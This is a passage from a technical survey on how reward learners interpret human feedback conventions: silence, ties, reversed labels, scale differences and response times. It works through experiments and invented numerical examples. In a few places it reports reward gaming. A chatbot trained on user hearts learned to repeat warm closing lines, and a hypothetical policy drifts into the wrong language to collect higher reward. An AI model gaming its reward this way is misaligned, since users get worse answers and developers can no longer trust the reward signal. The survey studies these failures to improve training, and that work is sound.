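After each session, the researchers asked participants to describe their strategy. One wrote "I tried to Reward only" and explained that the dog got no reward when it moved away from the rat. This is a trainer's own explanation of their silence, given shortly afterward.

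### Working out the trainer's habits

Loftin and colleagues built two learning algorithms on their model. For one of them, strategy-aware Bayesian learning (SABL), a developer must set μ+ and μ− in advance. For each position of the rat, SABL starts by giving all four moves the same probability of being the right one. After each move, it multiplies each candidate's probability by how likely the trainer's response would be if that candidate were right, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

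Inferring SABL, or I-SABL, estimates the trainer's habits as it goes. Explicit rewards soon settle the right move for some positions. I-SABL can then look back at how the trainer responded to right and wrong moves there, and use the pattern to interpret silence elsewhere. For each position, it chooses the move with the highest value of

α × (rewards − punishments) + β × silences

where the three counts refer to that move. The weight α is positive as long as the trainer is right more often than wrong. The weight β comes from the trainer's record, and it is positive if silence has tended to follow correct moves and negative if it has tended to follow mistakes. The same silence can thus count for an action with one trainer and against it with another.

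The researchers tested both algorithms on simulated trainers teaching a route through a grid with 192 possible correct behaviours. The table gives the average number of steps before the learner identified the correct one.

| Learner | Balanced trainer | Reward-focused trainer | Punishment-focused trainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-SABL | 44.4 | 68.7 | 76.2 |
| SABL, assuming a balanced trainer | 46.7 | 152.8 | 190.9 |
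| SABL, assuming a reward-focused trainer | 67.3 | 65.0 | Failed in most runs |
| SABL, assuming a punishment-focused trainer | 65.6 | Failed in most runs | 51.3 |

With a reward-focused trainer, ignoring silence more than doubled the time the learner needed, but it still learned the correct behaviour. A learner that assumed the opposite convention usually never did. With the balanced and reward-focused trainers, I-SABL was about as fast as a version of SABL that knew the convention from the start. With the punishment-focused trainer, I-SABL needed 76 steps, compared with 51 for that version of SABL. But it received only about 15 explicit responses in those 76 steps, so it learned a great deal from the trainer's silence. This was a favourable test, because the simulated trainers followed exactly the model that the algorithms assume.

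Human trainers were a harder test for the algorithms. In the second volunteer study, I-SABL learned a fully correct policy in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for SABL, which assumed a balanced trainer and so ignored silence. In the first study, SABL had reached 53%, compared with 17% and 19% for two algorithms that treat feedback as a numerical score. That advantage doesn't show the value of interpreting silence, because SABL ignored silence in that study too.

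SABL's fall from 53% to 23% is more telling, because the algorithm and its assumptions stayed the same while the share of dog trainers was larger in the second study. Loftin and colleagues attribute the slower learning to these trainers' habit of withholding feedback, which SABL discarded. If they are right, the same feedback model did much worse because the annotator pool changed. However, participants were not randomly assigned to the two studies, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

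I-SABL requires two things that preference data often lack. It requires some explicit feedback from each trainer, since there would be no way to infer what silence meant from a trainer who never responded. It also requires a record of which responses came from which trainer. A reward model trained on pooled records without annotators' identities can't infer any one person's habits.

Losey and O'Malley (2019), in *Enabling Robots to Infer How End-Users Teach and Learn Through Human-Robot Interaction*, generalised this idea beyond silence. Suppose a robot has to sort screws into short and long, and a person points at one short screw. Some people will pick the longest screw that they still consider short, which almost gives away the dividing line. Others will pick any short screw. The robot doesn't know which habit this person has, so it keeps a probability for every combination of a dividing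 line θ and a teaching strategy φ, and updates them all after each choice u:

new probability of (θ, φ) ∝ old probability of (θ, φ) × P(u given θ and φ)

Losey and O'Malley simulated 100,000 people. In one test, 90% of them used the more informative of two strategies, but the robot started with equal probabilities for both. It eventually performed as well as a robot given each person's strategy, and better over time than one programmed for only the more common strategy. In a second, more complex task, the robot had trouble distinguishing some strategies, but it still lost less reward than robots with a fixed assumption about which strategy people used.

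Both studies suggest that a learner can cope with varied conventions if it estimates the convention. Losey and O'Malley tested only simulated people and assumed that each person's strategy stays constant and doesn't depend on what the robot does.

### Telling trainers what silence will mean

A developer might avoid this inference by announcing a convention for silence. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, tried this with 26 volunteers who judged recordings of Pac-Man games. The volunteers pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. The game paused after every action to give them time, but they pressed neither key 30% of the time on average.

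Each volunteer first judged two videos without hearing anything about silence. The researchers then told 13 of them that Pac-Man would "take silence to mean that it did not make a mistake", and told the other 13 that it would take silence to mean it could have done better. Everyone then judged the same two videos again, mirrored left to right so that they looked new. Because all the volunteers judged the same actions both times, differences in the results can't come from differences in what they saw.

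The researchers used each set of judgments to guide a Pac-Man that was learning by trial and error and measured its average score over 1,000 games.

| Source of the judgments | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
| No trainer | 426 | 354 |
| Program that knows one winning strategy | 444 | 372 |
| People, with no instruction about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People who heard that silence means "good" | 447 | 371 |
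| People who heard that silence means "bad" | 459 | 410 |

People were better trainers than the program because they approved of several ways of winning, while the program marked down anything that differed from its own way. Announcing that silence meant "good" made people's judgments less useful, and announcing that it meant "bad" changed little. A written convention therefore doesn't guarantee better data, though 13 people per group is a small sample.

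Cederborg and colleagues then varied how the learner interpreted the silences. Treating them as "good" worked best, even with volunteers who had been told that silence would mean "bad". *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021), a survey, misreports this surprising result as evidence that an agent has to adjust its interpretation of silence to the instructions to perform well.

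It would be easy to conclude that people naturally use silence as approval, whatever anyone tells them. Cederborg and colleagues raise the possibility but also point to a serious confound. They had made the videos by playing the game themselves, so the actions in them were better than random ones. The learning algorithm estimated the probability that an action was good as

0.7^d / (0.7^d + 0.3^d)

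where d is the number of positive judgments minus the number of negative ones. An action that nobody had judged had d = 0 and a probability of 0.5. Counting one silence as "good" raised this to 0.7, and counting it as "bad" lowered it to 0.3. Treating silence as approval therefore steered the learner towards moves from the videos and away from moves that it had never seen anyone make. Because the moves in the videos were mostly sensible, this would help even if the silence had expressed no opinion at all. The researchers checked by labelling every action in the videos "good" and then every action "bad", and the first did significantly better.

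We therefore can't tell from the experiment what the volunteers meant. It does show that a learner can benefit from a wrong interpretation of silence if that interpretation happens to suit the data. A developer who picks whichever interpretation produces the better model could also pick a wrong one. If most of a chatbot's replies are good, counting unrated replies as approved may appear to work even if users didn't mean their silence as approval.

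### When the meaning changes during training

Losey and O'Malley's assumption that people's strategies don't depend on the learner is probably false. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, asked crowdworkers to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing some green squares. After every step, they moved a slider between punishment and reward, with "Do Nothing" in the middle. The researchers scripted the dog to behave badly, acceptably or well for two rounds, depending on the group, and then to take the same safe but roundabout route for everyone in the third.

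On a scale from −50 to 50, people gave the first step of that route an average of +9.8 if their dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had already been taking the route, and −10.8 if it had been good. They judged the step against what they had come to expect, praising it when it was an improvement and rebuking it when it showed a lack of progress or was a step backwards.

MacGlashan and colleagues argue that such feedback resembles the advantage, which is the value of an action minus the average value of what the learner currently does. Suppose the right move is worth 10 and the only alternative is worth 4. If the learner makes the right move with probability p, its average is 10p + 4(1 − p), and the advantage of the right move is 6(1 − p). That is 5.4 when the learner gets it right one time in ten, 0.6 when it gets it right nine times in ten, and 0 once it always does. On this account, praise fades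 because the learner has learned the move. Earlier studies had noticed trainers giving less feedback over time, although the researchers acknowledge that tiredness could also explain this.

The crowdworkers responded to every step, so the experiment is direct evidence about praise and blame and only indirect evidence about silence. It still implies that a trainer who begins by rewarding good moves and ignoring bad ones may end up ignoring good moves too, because the learner no longer needs the encouragement. One of Loftin and colleagues' participants described doing almost exactly this, cutting back to occasional random rewards as the dog improved. A learner that had correctly inferred early on that silence meant a bad move would then become less confident in the moves it had just learned. In the first volunteer study, 85% of sessions had the same classification in both halves, so most people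 were more consistent than this, at least in broad terms.

MacGlashan and colleagues proposed COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), an algorithm that makes no change when the trainer says nothing. If an algorithm instead averaged in a zero for each silence, the score of a well-learned action would fall from 1 after a single reward to 0.1 after nine silences. COACH avoids this, but it doesn't use the information that I-SABL extracts from silence. In one demonstration, COACH learned five behaviours on a small wheeled robot in under two minutes each, but the trainer was one of the researchers and knew how the algorithm worked.

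In preference training, the model also changes between rounds of data collection. A developer who has measured how often a pool of annotators skips good and bad answers might need to measure this again after the model improves.

### Silence in language-model training

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) generalized the idea. When people can choose between several kinds of feedback, the kind they choose is also evidence. Someone who switches a robot off has decided not to correct it or explain anything, which suggests that stopping it mattered more. Silence can be one of the options too, so choosing it can also be evidence.

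Developers who train language models on conversations have made different decisions about what it means when a user simply moves on. *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024) uses a language model to label each user's response as feedback. The labelling instructions list moving on to the next stage as a positive sign, which builds in a convention that no comment is approval, but they also tell the labelling model to lean towards negative if the response sounds neutral. The method in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) makes almost no change to the trained model when the user's next message is unrelated to the last answer, so it treats no comment as uninformative, much as COACH does.

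*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) shows how misread feedback can make training fail. A small language model shopped in a simulated online store by day and trained at night on the purchases its user seemed to like. A separate model judged which ones those were from the user's reactions. One version of the judge mistook "thank you so much for trying" for approval when the user was giving up. In three of five training runs, the score fell after the first night from about 13 out of 100 to between 0 and 3, because the model had learned to buy nothing.

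Kongsilp then built a judge that first checks whether the user has given a clear verdict, and ignores silence, polite thanks or moving on. Four of five runs stayed close to the best achievable score for two weeks. By day 60, those four had dropped to between 9 and 22, which Kongsilp attributes to having too few clear verdicts to learn from. The users were simulated, and Kongsilp had designed how they responded.

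Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, come closest to applying Loftin's model to reward models. They consider a user who may copy a good answer but never copies a bad one. In Loftin's notation, μ− is 1, and μ+ is the probability that a satisfied user doesn't copy. For every answer, their method, ImplicitRM, estimates how likely the user is to be satisfied and how likely the user is to act. The second estimate matters because people often copy factual answers but seldom copy a friendly chat, however much they enjoy it.

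The researchers tested ImplicitRM on three datasets of explicit ratings after hiding some of the positive ones. On one dataset, UltraFeedback, a reward model that treated every uncopied answer as bad explained 15% of the variation in the true ratings, while ImplicitRM explained 52%. The gap was widest when satisfied users rarely acted, because silence is then a poor measure of satisfaction. The error also carried over into policy training, where a language model scored 0.84 on the safety benchmark HarmBench with the naive reward model and 0.93 with ImplicitRM.

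This experiment shows how misinterpreted silence in feedback affects the behaviour of a trained language model, which the studies with cartoon dogs could not show. However, the silence was artificial, and every simulated user followed the same rule. ImplicitRM estimates the chance of a reaction from the prompt and the answer, without information about the reader. If one group of users often copied good answers and another rarely did, the method could not distinguish the groups unless they also asked about different things.

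## How a misread convention biases a learned reward

Unlike the simulated users in the ImplicitRM experiment, real annotator pools may follow different rules about when to react. If they do, a developer who fits a single rule to all of them will make errors whose size and direction depend on the kind of feedback. The worked examples illustrate these errors with invented numbers, so they show what can go wrong but not how often.

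*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* treats every kind of feedback as a choice that depends on reward. Once conventions differ, the probability of a feedback act depends on two things:

P(act | quality, convention)

The usual learner fits one feedback model, P(act | quality), to everyone. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, put this in an equation. Let g be the true rule that turns a person's reward R into behaviour, and f the rule that the learner assumes. With unlimited data, the learner settles on a reward R′ for which

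f(R′) = g(R)

If f and g differ, R′ can differ from R, and more data won't help. Skalse and Abate study learners that infer a reward from actions rather than ratings, but the same reasoning applies to ratings.

### Scores from two pools

Suppose each response has a true quality q between 1 and 5. Annotators in pool A report q. Annotators in pool B stay closer to the middle of the scale and report 3 + 0.5(q − 3).

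Pool B gives a response of quality 4.5 a score of 3.75, and pool A gives a response of quality 4 a score of 4. A developer who puts these scores in one list will rank the worse response first. Near the bottom of the scale, pool B's scores are too high, so a response of quality 1.5 gets 2.25 and ranks above a response of quality 2 that pool A scored accurately.

A single annotator still ranks the responses correctly, since someone in pool B would give the two good responses 3.75 and 3.5. The order is also correct if each response gets equal numbers of scores from both pools. The averages are then 4.125 and 3.75, so the gap shrinks from 0.5 to 0.375, but the better response still scores higher. The order can reverse only when different pools judge different responses.

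A developer who knows pool B's habit can undo it by subtracting 3, doubling the result and adding 3 again. Without that knowledge, the standard advice is to trust only the order in which each annotator ranks things. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, show that this advice throws away usable information. They consider two reviewers who each score one of two items, assigned at random. The reviewers may use any conventions at all, as long as each gives higher scores to better items. No fixed rule for picking the better item can beat a coin toss under every possible pair of conventions, but a rule that includes some chance can. It picks the item with the higher score with probability

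(1 + w) / 2, where, for example, w = d / (1 + d)

and d is the difference between the scores. In the example above, half the time pool A gets the better response, the scores are 4.5 and 3.5, and the rule is right with probability 0.75. The other half of the time, the scores are 4 and 3.75, and it is right with probability 0.4. Its average is 57.5%, while always choosing the higher score would be right exactly half the time. The gain is small, and the proof relies on random assignment.

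Real annotators do differ in this way. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) estimated a separate slope and offset for each of 1,394 people who scored responses from 0 to 100 in the PRISM dataset. The typical error in predicting a person's scores fell to 23.3 points, from 25.5 with one slope and offset for everyone. Most of the improvement came from the offsets, which reflect that some people score higher than others. The correction left the predicted order of each person's responses essentially unchanged, and accuracy on pairs stayed at 68.34%.

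Raj also tested whether six characteristics, including region, explained the differences. After correction for multiple tests, only the relationship between gender and the offset remained, and it accounted for under 2% of the variation. This counts against the simple view that each region has its own scoring habit, though the test could have missed a weak regional effect. As with Paul's scores, a low offset may reflect strict standards rather than a strict scale.

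### Choices that the learner reads backwards

In a pairwise choice there is no scale to use differently, so a convention has to do something more drastic to cause an error. Suppose annotators truly prefer response X to response Y 80% of the time, but the learner takes a share s of them to mean the opposite of what they mean. The record will then show a preference for X of

0.8(1 − s) + 0.2s

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward gap is the logarithm of the odds.

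| Share read backwards | Recorded preference for X | Learned reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| 0.1 | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| 0.3 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.38 | −0.49 |

When the feedback of 30% of annotators is read in reverse, the learner still prefers X, but the reward gap is about a third of its true size. Larger gaps shrink proportionally more. A true preference of 95%, a gap of 2.94, would appear as 68%, a gap of 0.75. The learner prefers the wrong response only when the feedback of more than half the annotators is reversed.

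A developer who knows s can recover the true preference by subtracting s from the recorded one and dividing by 1 − 2s, which gives (0.62 − 0.3) / 0.4 = 0.8. At s = 0.5 the formula divides by zero, because the record no longer contains any information about the preference. Estimating s is harder. *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) uses the same formula for flipped labels and notes that the data can identify the flip rate only below one half. A recorded preference of 0.38, for instance, fits a true preference of 0.8 with 70% of annotators reversed and a true preference of 0.2 with 30% reversed equally well. The learner therefore has to assume that it interprets most annotators correctly.

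Neither the research on silence nor the dog-training experiments gave much reason to expect that most annotators in a whole workforce would be reversed, but a reversed majority within one topic or language is easier to imagine. Suppose one language supplies an eighth of the comparisons, and 80% of its annotators are reversed while nobody else is. The overall reversed share is only 10%, and the average preference across the dataset falls from 0.80 to 0.74, which looks harmless. In that one language, however, it falls to 0.32, and the reward model learns to score worse responses higher. The cause could be as simple as a form on which 1 means "worst", given to people whose schools use 1 as the top grade.

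Experiments with artificially flipped labels fit this account. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) flipped labels at random in several preference datasets and found reward models fairly robust, although they became less confident. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) simulated flips that clustered around a feature of the responses unrelated to true preference. With 40% of labels flipped this way, none of the methods tested recovered the direction of the true preference.

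Some newer methods allow for such clustering. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) lets the probability of a flip depend on the content of the responses and the relation between them. The more general model in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) does too. The 2025 paper addresses flips caused by distracted annotators and malicious edits, but the same mathematics could describe flips caused by a misread convention.

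### What happens to ties

What a tie pressed out of courtesy does to the reward depends on how the developer handles ties, and on why people declare them.

Two old statistical models extend the Bradley–Terry formula to ties. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, set them side by side. Both give each response a positive strength, λ, whose logarithm is the reward. In the model that Rao and Kupper published in 1967, a judge declares a tie when the difference between two items falls below the judge's threshold of perception:

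P(X beats Y) = λX / (λX + νλY)

The tie parameter ν is 1 for someone who never declares a tie and grows with the threshold. At ν = 3, two equally good responses tie half the time.

Suppose X has strength 2 and Y has strength 1. If ν is 1, X wins two-thirds of the comparisons and Y wins one-third, so the odds are 2. If ν is 3, X wins 40%, Y wins 14% and 46% are ties. A developer who discards the ties gets odds of 0.4 / 0.143 = 2.8, so the annotators who were more reluctant to choose seem to hold the stronger preference.

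Davidson's model, from 1970, has a different starting point. It requires the ratio of wins to equal the ratio of strengths, however many ties there are:

P(X beats Y) = λX / (λX + λY + 2ν√(λXλY))

The probability that Y wins has the same denominator, so the denominator cancels and the odds after discarding ties are 2 for any ν. If annotators behave as Davidson's formula describes, discarding their ties does no harm beyond the loss of data.

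Discarding ties is common. Chen and colleagues quote the developers of Llama 3, Meta's language model, who discarded pairs with similar responses before training. Other developers make annotators choose anyway. In *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) analyse this practice under the Rao–Kupper model, assuming that people who would have declared a tie pick at random. They prove that the learned reward gap is then too small. Giving each tie a label of 0.5 has the same effect on average.

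| Treatment of ties | Rao–Kupper, ν = 3 | Davidson, ν = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| True odds | 2 | 2 |
| Learned odds if the developer discards ties | 2.8 | 2 |
| Learned odds if ties count half for each side | 1.69 | 1.41 |

So the same reticent pool can make quality differences look too large or too small, though the order doesn't change in either case. A developer can't tell which model is right from a single pair of responses, because a record of 40% wins, 46% ties and 14% losses fits both the Rao–Kupper model with odds of 2 and Davidson's with odds of 2.8. The developer would need to compare the two models over many pairs, separately for each pool.

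### Ratings that never arrive

Unrated replies can cause the largest errors because most replies never get a rating. Suppose a chatbot serves two pools of users, each in a different language, and 70% of its replies are good in both. Users in pool A give a thumbs-up to 10% of good replies and a thumbs-down to 20% of bad ones. Users in pool B praise less and complain more, giving a thumbs-up to 2% of good replies and a thumbs-down to 60% of bad ones. The table shows what happens to 1,000 replies in each language.

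| | Pool A | Pool B |
|---|---|---|
| Good replies | 700 | 700 |
| Thumbs-up | 70 | 14 |
| Thumbs-down | 60 | 180 |
| No rating | 870 | 806 |
| Average, with silence as 0 | +0.01 | −0.166 |
| Share of thumbs-up among ratings | 54% | 7% |

If the developer scores a thumbs-up as 1, a thumbs-down as −1 and silence as 0, the chatbot appears noticeably worse in pool B's language. Dropping the silent cases exaggerates the difference. In Loftin's terms, the two pools have different probabilities of staying silent after good and bad work. Someone who knew those probabilities could correct for the difference, since 70 / 0.10 and 14 / 0.02 both equal 700.

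The developer can't work out the share of good replies, how often users praise good ones and how often they criticise bad ones from the ratings alone, because the ratings provide only two counts for these three unknowns. Pool B's 14 thumbs-up and 180 thumbs-down would also appear if only 20% of the replies were good and users praised 7% of the good ones and criticised 22.5% of the bad ones.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model that treats silence as the lower of two values. Users of Meta's chatbot could put a heart on a reply, and the researchers labelled each reply 1 if it received a heart and 0 if it did not. Only about 0.1% of replies received one. Hearts clustered in certain kinds of conversation, such as bonding with the AI and personal writing. The reward model sometimes penalised valid refusals, because people seldom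 put a heart on a refusal. The study didn't compare groups of users, but it shows that a reward model can learn when people react as well as what they value.

### When an error in the scores changes behaviour

A biased reward does not always produce a biased policy. In the standard setup, the ideal policy gives each response a probability proportional to

(initial probability) × exp(reward / τ)

where τ is the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Adding the same amount to the reward of every possible response to a prompt multiplies all these values by the same factor, which disappears when they are rescaled to add up to 1. If pool B's convention lowers every reply to a prompt by 0.176, the policy stays the same.

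The offset stops cancelling once the policy can vary the feature tied to it. Suppose a user writes in pool B's language, but the model can reply in either language. If the reward model gives every reply its language's average, switching to pool A's language raises the reward by 0.176 without improving quality. With τ = 0.1, this multiplies the odds of switching by exp(1.76), or about 5.8. A model that initially replied in the wrong language 5% of the time would end up doing so about 23% of the time.

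If the reward model can also judge quality, the incentive to switch languages would depend on how good the reply is. Expected feedback on a good reply is +0.10 from pool A and +0.02 from pool B, and on a bad reply it is −0.20 and −0.60. Switching from pool B's language to pool A's therefore raises expected feedback by 0.08 for a good reply and 0.40 for a bad one, so training would most strongly encourage the model to leave pool B's language on the questions it answers worst.

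Besides language, a model can vary its tone, the length of its replies, how readily it refuses and how it ends a conversation. Han and colleagues observed that users often give hearts to close a conversation on a warm note. Closing lines were therefore associated with hearts, and when the researchers put too much weight on predicted hearts, the model began to repeat lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!".

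A constant offset can also matter if developers compare scores across prompts. For example, if they keep only the highest-scoring conversations for further training, they would discard more of pool B's, although the two sets are equally good.

### Conventions that go with content

These examples have something in common, which a formula for the average score of a response x makes clearer:

average score of x = Σ P(convention c | x) × (score that convention c gives to the quality of x)

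The sum runs over all the conventions in use. If the mix of conventions is the same for every response, the average score depends only on quality. The average may compress or stretch differences in quality, and more data won't correct this. But it won't favour one kind of content, and it will rank responses correctly as long as it rises with quality. If the mix changes with x, two equally good responses can get different scores. A reward model therefore makes a systematic error in favour of some content only when convention is correlated with content.

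Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, give a more general version of this condition, which they take from causal inference research and call unconfoundedness. They stress that it concerns who scores the texts, not what the texts contain. In their example, medical experts ask more specialised questions than ordinary users and also prefer more technical answers, so a reward model may fail to separate the effect of the question from the preferences of the person asking it.

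The experiment used a dataset with two kinds of prompt and two annotator objectives, helpfulness and harmlessness. Synthetic labels stood in for the choices of someone with the other objective. The training sets differed in how often the prompt matched the annotator's objective. When the two always matched in training, all three reward models scored below 55% on mismatched cases, close to guessing, even though each model received the annotator's objective as an input. Accuracy rose as the training data included more mismatched cases.

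The annotators in this experiment differed in values, not conventions, but the lesson applies to conventions too. Recording which pool an annotator belongs to isn't enough if each pool judges only its own material. Both pools have to judge some of the same responses. A developer can arrange that with paid annotators by assigning items at random. But chatbot users write their own prompts, usually in their own language and about their own concerns, so convention and content are likely to be correlated from the start.

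### Why more feedback cannot settle the question

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone is not enough to learn both a pool's convention and its preferences, however large the record. They describe a person by a reward function R and a "planner" p, which is whatever turns the reward into behaviour. A feedback convention is part of the planner, and the learner's only data is the behaviour, p(R).

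Any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, given a suitable planner. Three people could behave identically even if one wants R and pursues it sensibly, another wants the opposite, −R, and always acts against it, and a third wants nothing and acts from habit. Observing them for longer wouldn't tell them apart. In preference training, annotators who choose X over Y 62% of the time may like X and follow the expected convention, or like Y and follow the reverse.

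Armstrong and Mindermann spend most of the paper arguing against the assumption that the simplest explanation is probably right. Describing the reversed person takes hardly more information than describing the sensible one, because the description adds only two minus signs. The person who acts from habit is simpler still to describe, since the description consists of the behaviour and an empty reward. A realistic account of human biases is longer than any of these. The argument depends on the language used to measure simplicity, and Armstrong and Mindermann accept that contrived languages would give a different answer.

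They conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about people's rewards or planners, which no amount of observation could supply. Such assumptions are often easy to make. I-SABL could learn what a trainer's silence meant because it assumed that an explicit reward meant approval. A developer could likewise give each pool a few test responses of known quality. If pool B scores a response of quality 4.5 at 3.75 and one of quality 2 at 2.5, those two scores determine its linear rule.

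The difficulty is in the word "known". A developer can reasonably assume that everyone prefers the correct answer to an arithmetic problem, but pool B might give an apology or a piece of advice 3.75 because it really thinks less of the response. The developer then has to assume that the two pools value the response equally, which is the point in question. Adopting a single strict feedback model hides this problem without solving it. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) explains that a more restrictive model reduces the uncertainty one can measure but increases the unknown error if the model is wrong.

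### How much a slightly wrong model matters

Every feedback model is somewhat wrong, so it matters whether small errors in the model cause small or large errors in the learned reward. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reach two conclusions that seem to conflict.

Hong and colleagues first prove that, for tasks with continuous actions, a person's behaviour can be arbitrarily close to the assumed model and still lead the learner to a badly wrong reward. They do this by constructing a hypothetical person whose behaviour departs from the model at exactly the actions in the dataset. They think such a case is unlikely in practice.

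Their second result is more reassuring. They measure the error in the model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. Under certain assumptions,

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × average KL divergence

so improving the model of the person lowers the ceiling on the error. The constant c comes from the main assumption, strong log-concavity. It requires the logarithm of each action's probability to curve downward by at least a minimum amount as the reward parameters change.

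The researchers tested this with simulated people who were short-sighted or misjudged the physics of their surroundings, and with data from ten volunteers who played Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. The volunteers tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the landing pad. As the researchers moved the assumed model closer to the volunteers' behaviour, the error in the inferred reward fell, with no sign of sudden failures.

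This is encouraging for modest differences in convention, but its reach is limited. The volunteers demonstrated a task and did not rate anything, and the researchers combined all ten into one average player, so the test had no groups with different habits. The log-concavity assumption can also fail in simple cases. If 30% of annotators use a reversed convention, the chance that someone picks the worse response never drops below 0.3, however much better the other one is, and this levelling-off violates the assumption. Even where the bound holds, it guarantees little for a reversed convention, because that is already a large error in the model.

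*Human irrationality* (2021) found in simulations that assuming the wrong type of behaviour damaged the inferred reward far more than irrationality the learner knew about did. By the same logic, an unusual feedback convention need not make a pool's data worse, provided the learner models it correctly.

Skalse and Abate are less optimistic than Hong and colleagues. They find that very mild errors in the behavioural model can cause very large errors in the reward. They object that log-concavity is hard to interpret, and that the earlier analysis assumes a single reward fits the data best, which is usually false. They also reject its measure of error, the squared distance between reward parameters, because two rewards can be close by that measure and still rank policies in opposite orders.

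The score example illustrates this last objection. When pool B judges the response of quality 4.5 and pool A judges the one of quality 4, the scores are 3.75 and 4. The total squared error is 0.56, and the scores put the responses in the wrong order. When pool B judges both, the scores are 3.75 and 3.5, so the total squared error rises to 0.81 but the order is right.

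## Using annotators' response time as evidence of preference strength

The Bradley–Terry formula does not account for how long an annotator takes to choose. Some newer methods treat a slow choice as a sign that the annotator saw little difference between the two responses. This fits psychologists' finding that, in simple decisions, people choose faster when they like one option much more than the other. These methods treat the pause itself as feedback, and most give it the same meaning for every annotator.

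In conversation, listeners hear a delay as reluctance. These methods still treat a slow choice of X over Y as a preference for X, but a weaker one.

### The drift-diffusion model

Most of this work uses the drift-diffusion model, which psychologists developed to explain both what people choose and how long they take. In the model, a person gathers evidence about two options over time. The running total starts at zero and tends to drift towards the option the person values more, but it fluctuates randomly along the way. Each option has a boundary, and the person chooses the option whose boundary the total reaches first.

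The drift v is the difference in value between the options. The boundaries are at +a and −a, where a measures the person's caution, and the wobbles have a fixed standard size. If a choice of the more valued option counts as +1 and a choice of the other as −1, then

average choice = tanh(av)

average time = (a/v) × tanh(av)

average choice / average time = v/a

The function tanh rises in an S-shape from −1 to 1. The average decision time is longest, at a², when the options are equally good.

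The chance of picking the more valued option is 1 / (1 + exp(−2av)). This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the difference in value multiplied by 2a, so caution has the same effect on choices as the reliability factor β. More cautious people choose more consistently, but they also take longer.

Suppose Lena, Omar and Ruth all prefer response X to response Y by the same amount, v = 1. Lena's caution is a = 1. Omar likes to be surer before deciding, so his is a = 2. Ruth is as cautious as Lena but is reading in her second language, so she needs one extra unit of time before she can start comparing. The learner assumes a = 1 for everyone and ignores reading time.

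| Annotator | Average time | Chooses X | Strength inferred from choices alone | Strength inferred from choices and times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lena | 0.76 | 88% | 1 | 1 |
| Omar, more cautious | 1.93 | 98% | 2 | 0.50 |
| Ruth, slower reader | 1.76 | 88% | 1 | 0.43 |

Omar is like the buyer who goes quiet to think. He is the most consistent of the three, but because he responds slowly, the learner estimates his preference to be half as strong as Lena's. When the learner uses choices alone, it makes the opposite error and estimates his preference to be twice as strong as hers. It misjudges Ruth's preference only when it uses her response times.

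The learner could detect a problem because, with a = 1, no average time can exceed 1, and Omar's and Ruth's are both well above that. Their times alone don't show whether caution or slow reading is responsible, but their choices help, because Omar chooses more consistently than Lena and Ruth does not.

If Omar judges enough pairs, the learner can correct the error. His choices give av = 2 and the ratio gives v/a = 0.5. Multiplying them cancels a, his caution, and leaves v² = 1, so v = 1. This works only if the random wobbles are equally large for everyone. The correction doesn't help Ruth, because the learner first has to subtract her reading time.

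### From bandits to reward models

*Learning Preferences and User Engagement Using Choice and Time Data* (2016) was an early attempt to learn preferences from choices and response times with this kind of model. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) later applied it to bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly asks someone to choose between two options and tries to identify the best option overall before time runs out.

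Their main point is that choices give little information about how strong a strong preference is. With a = 1, someone with v = 2 picks the better option 98.2% of the time and someone with v = 3 picks it 99.8% of the time. It would take hundreds of choices to tell these two people apart. Their average response times are 0.48 and 0.33, a difference that would show up in a few dozen decisions.

For each pair of options, Li and colleagues divide the average choice by the average time, then use linear regression to estimate how much the person values each feature of the options. The estimates all come out divided by a, which is harmless in their setting because dividing one person's values by the same number doesn't change which option that person values most.

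Li and colleagues tested the method on three datasets of real choices and response times, fitting the model to each participant separately and then simulating further decisions. Adding response times consistently made the learner pick the wrong option less often. The results were almost the same when the time participants needed to take in the options was not subtracted. However, they warn that response times may be unreliable in crowdsourcing, where people's attention varies.

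Reward models pose a further difficulty because annotators usually judge each pair only once or a few times, so there is no average time to divide by. The learner has to predict it, and an error in the prediction goes straight into the reward. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, designed a loss function, the quantity that training minimises, to limit the damage:

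(Y − (T − t) × r₀ − r × t)²

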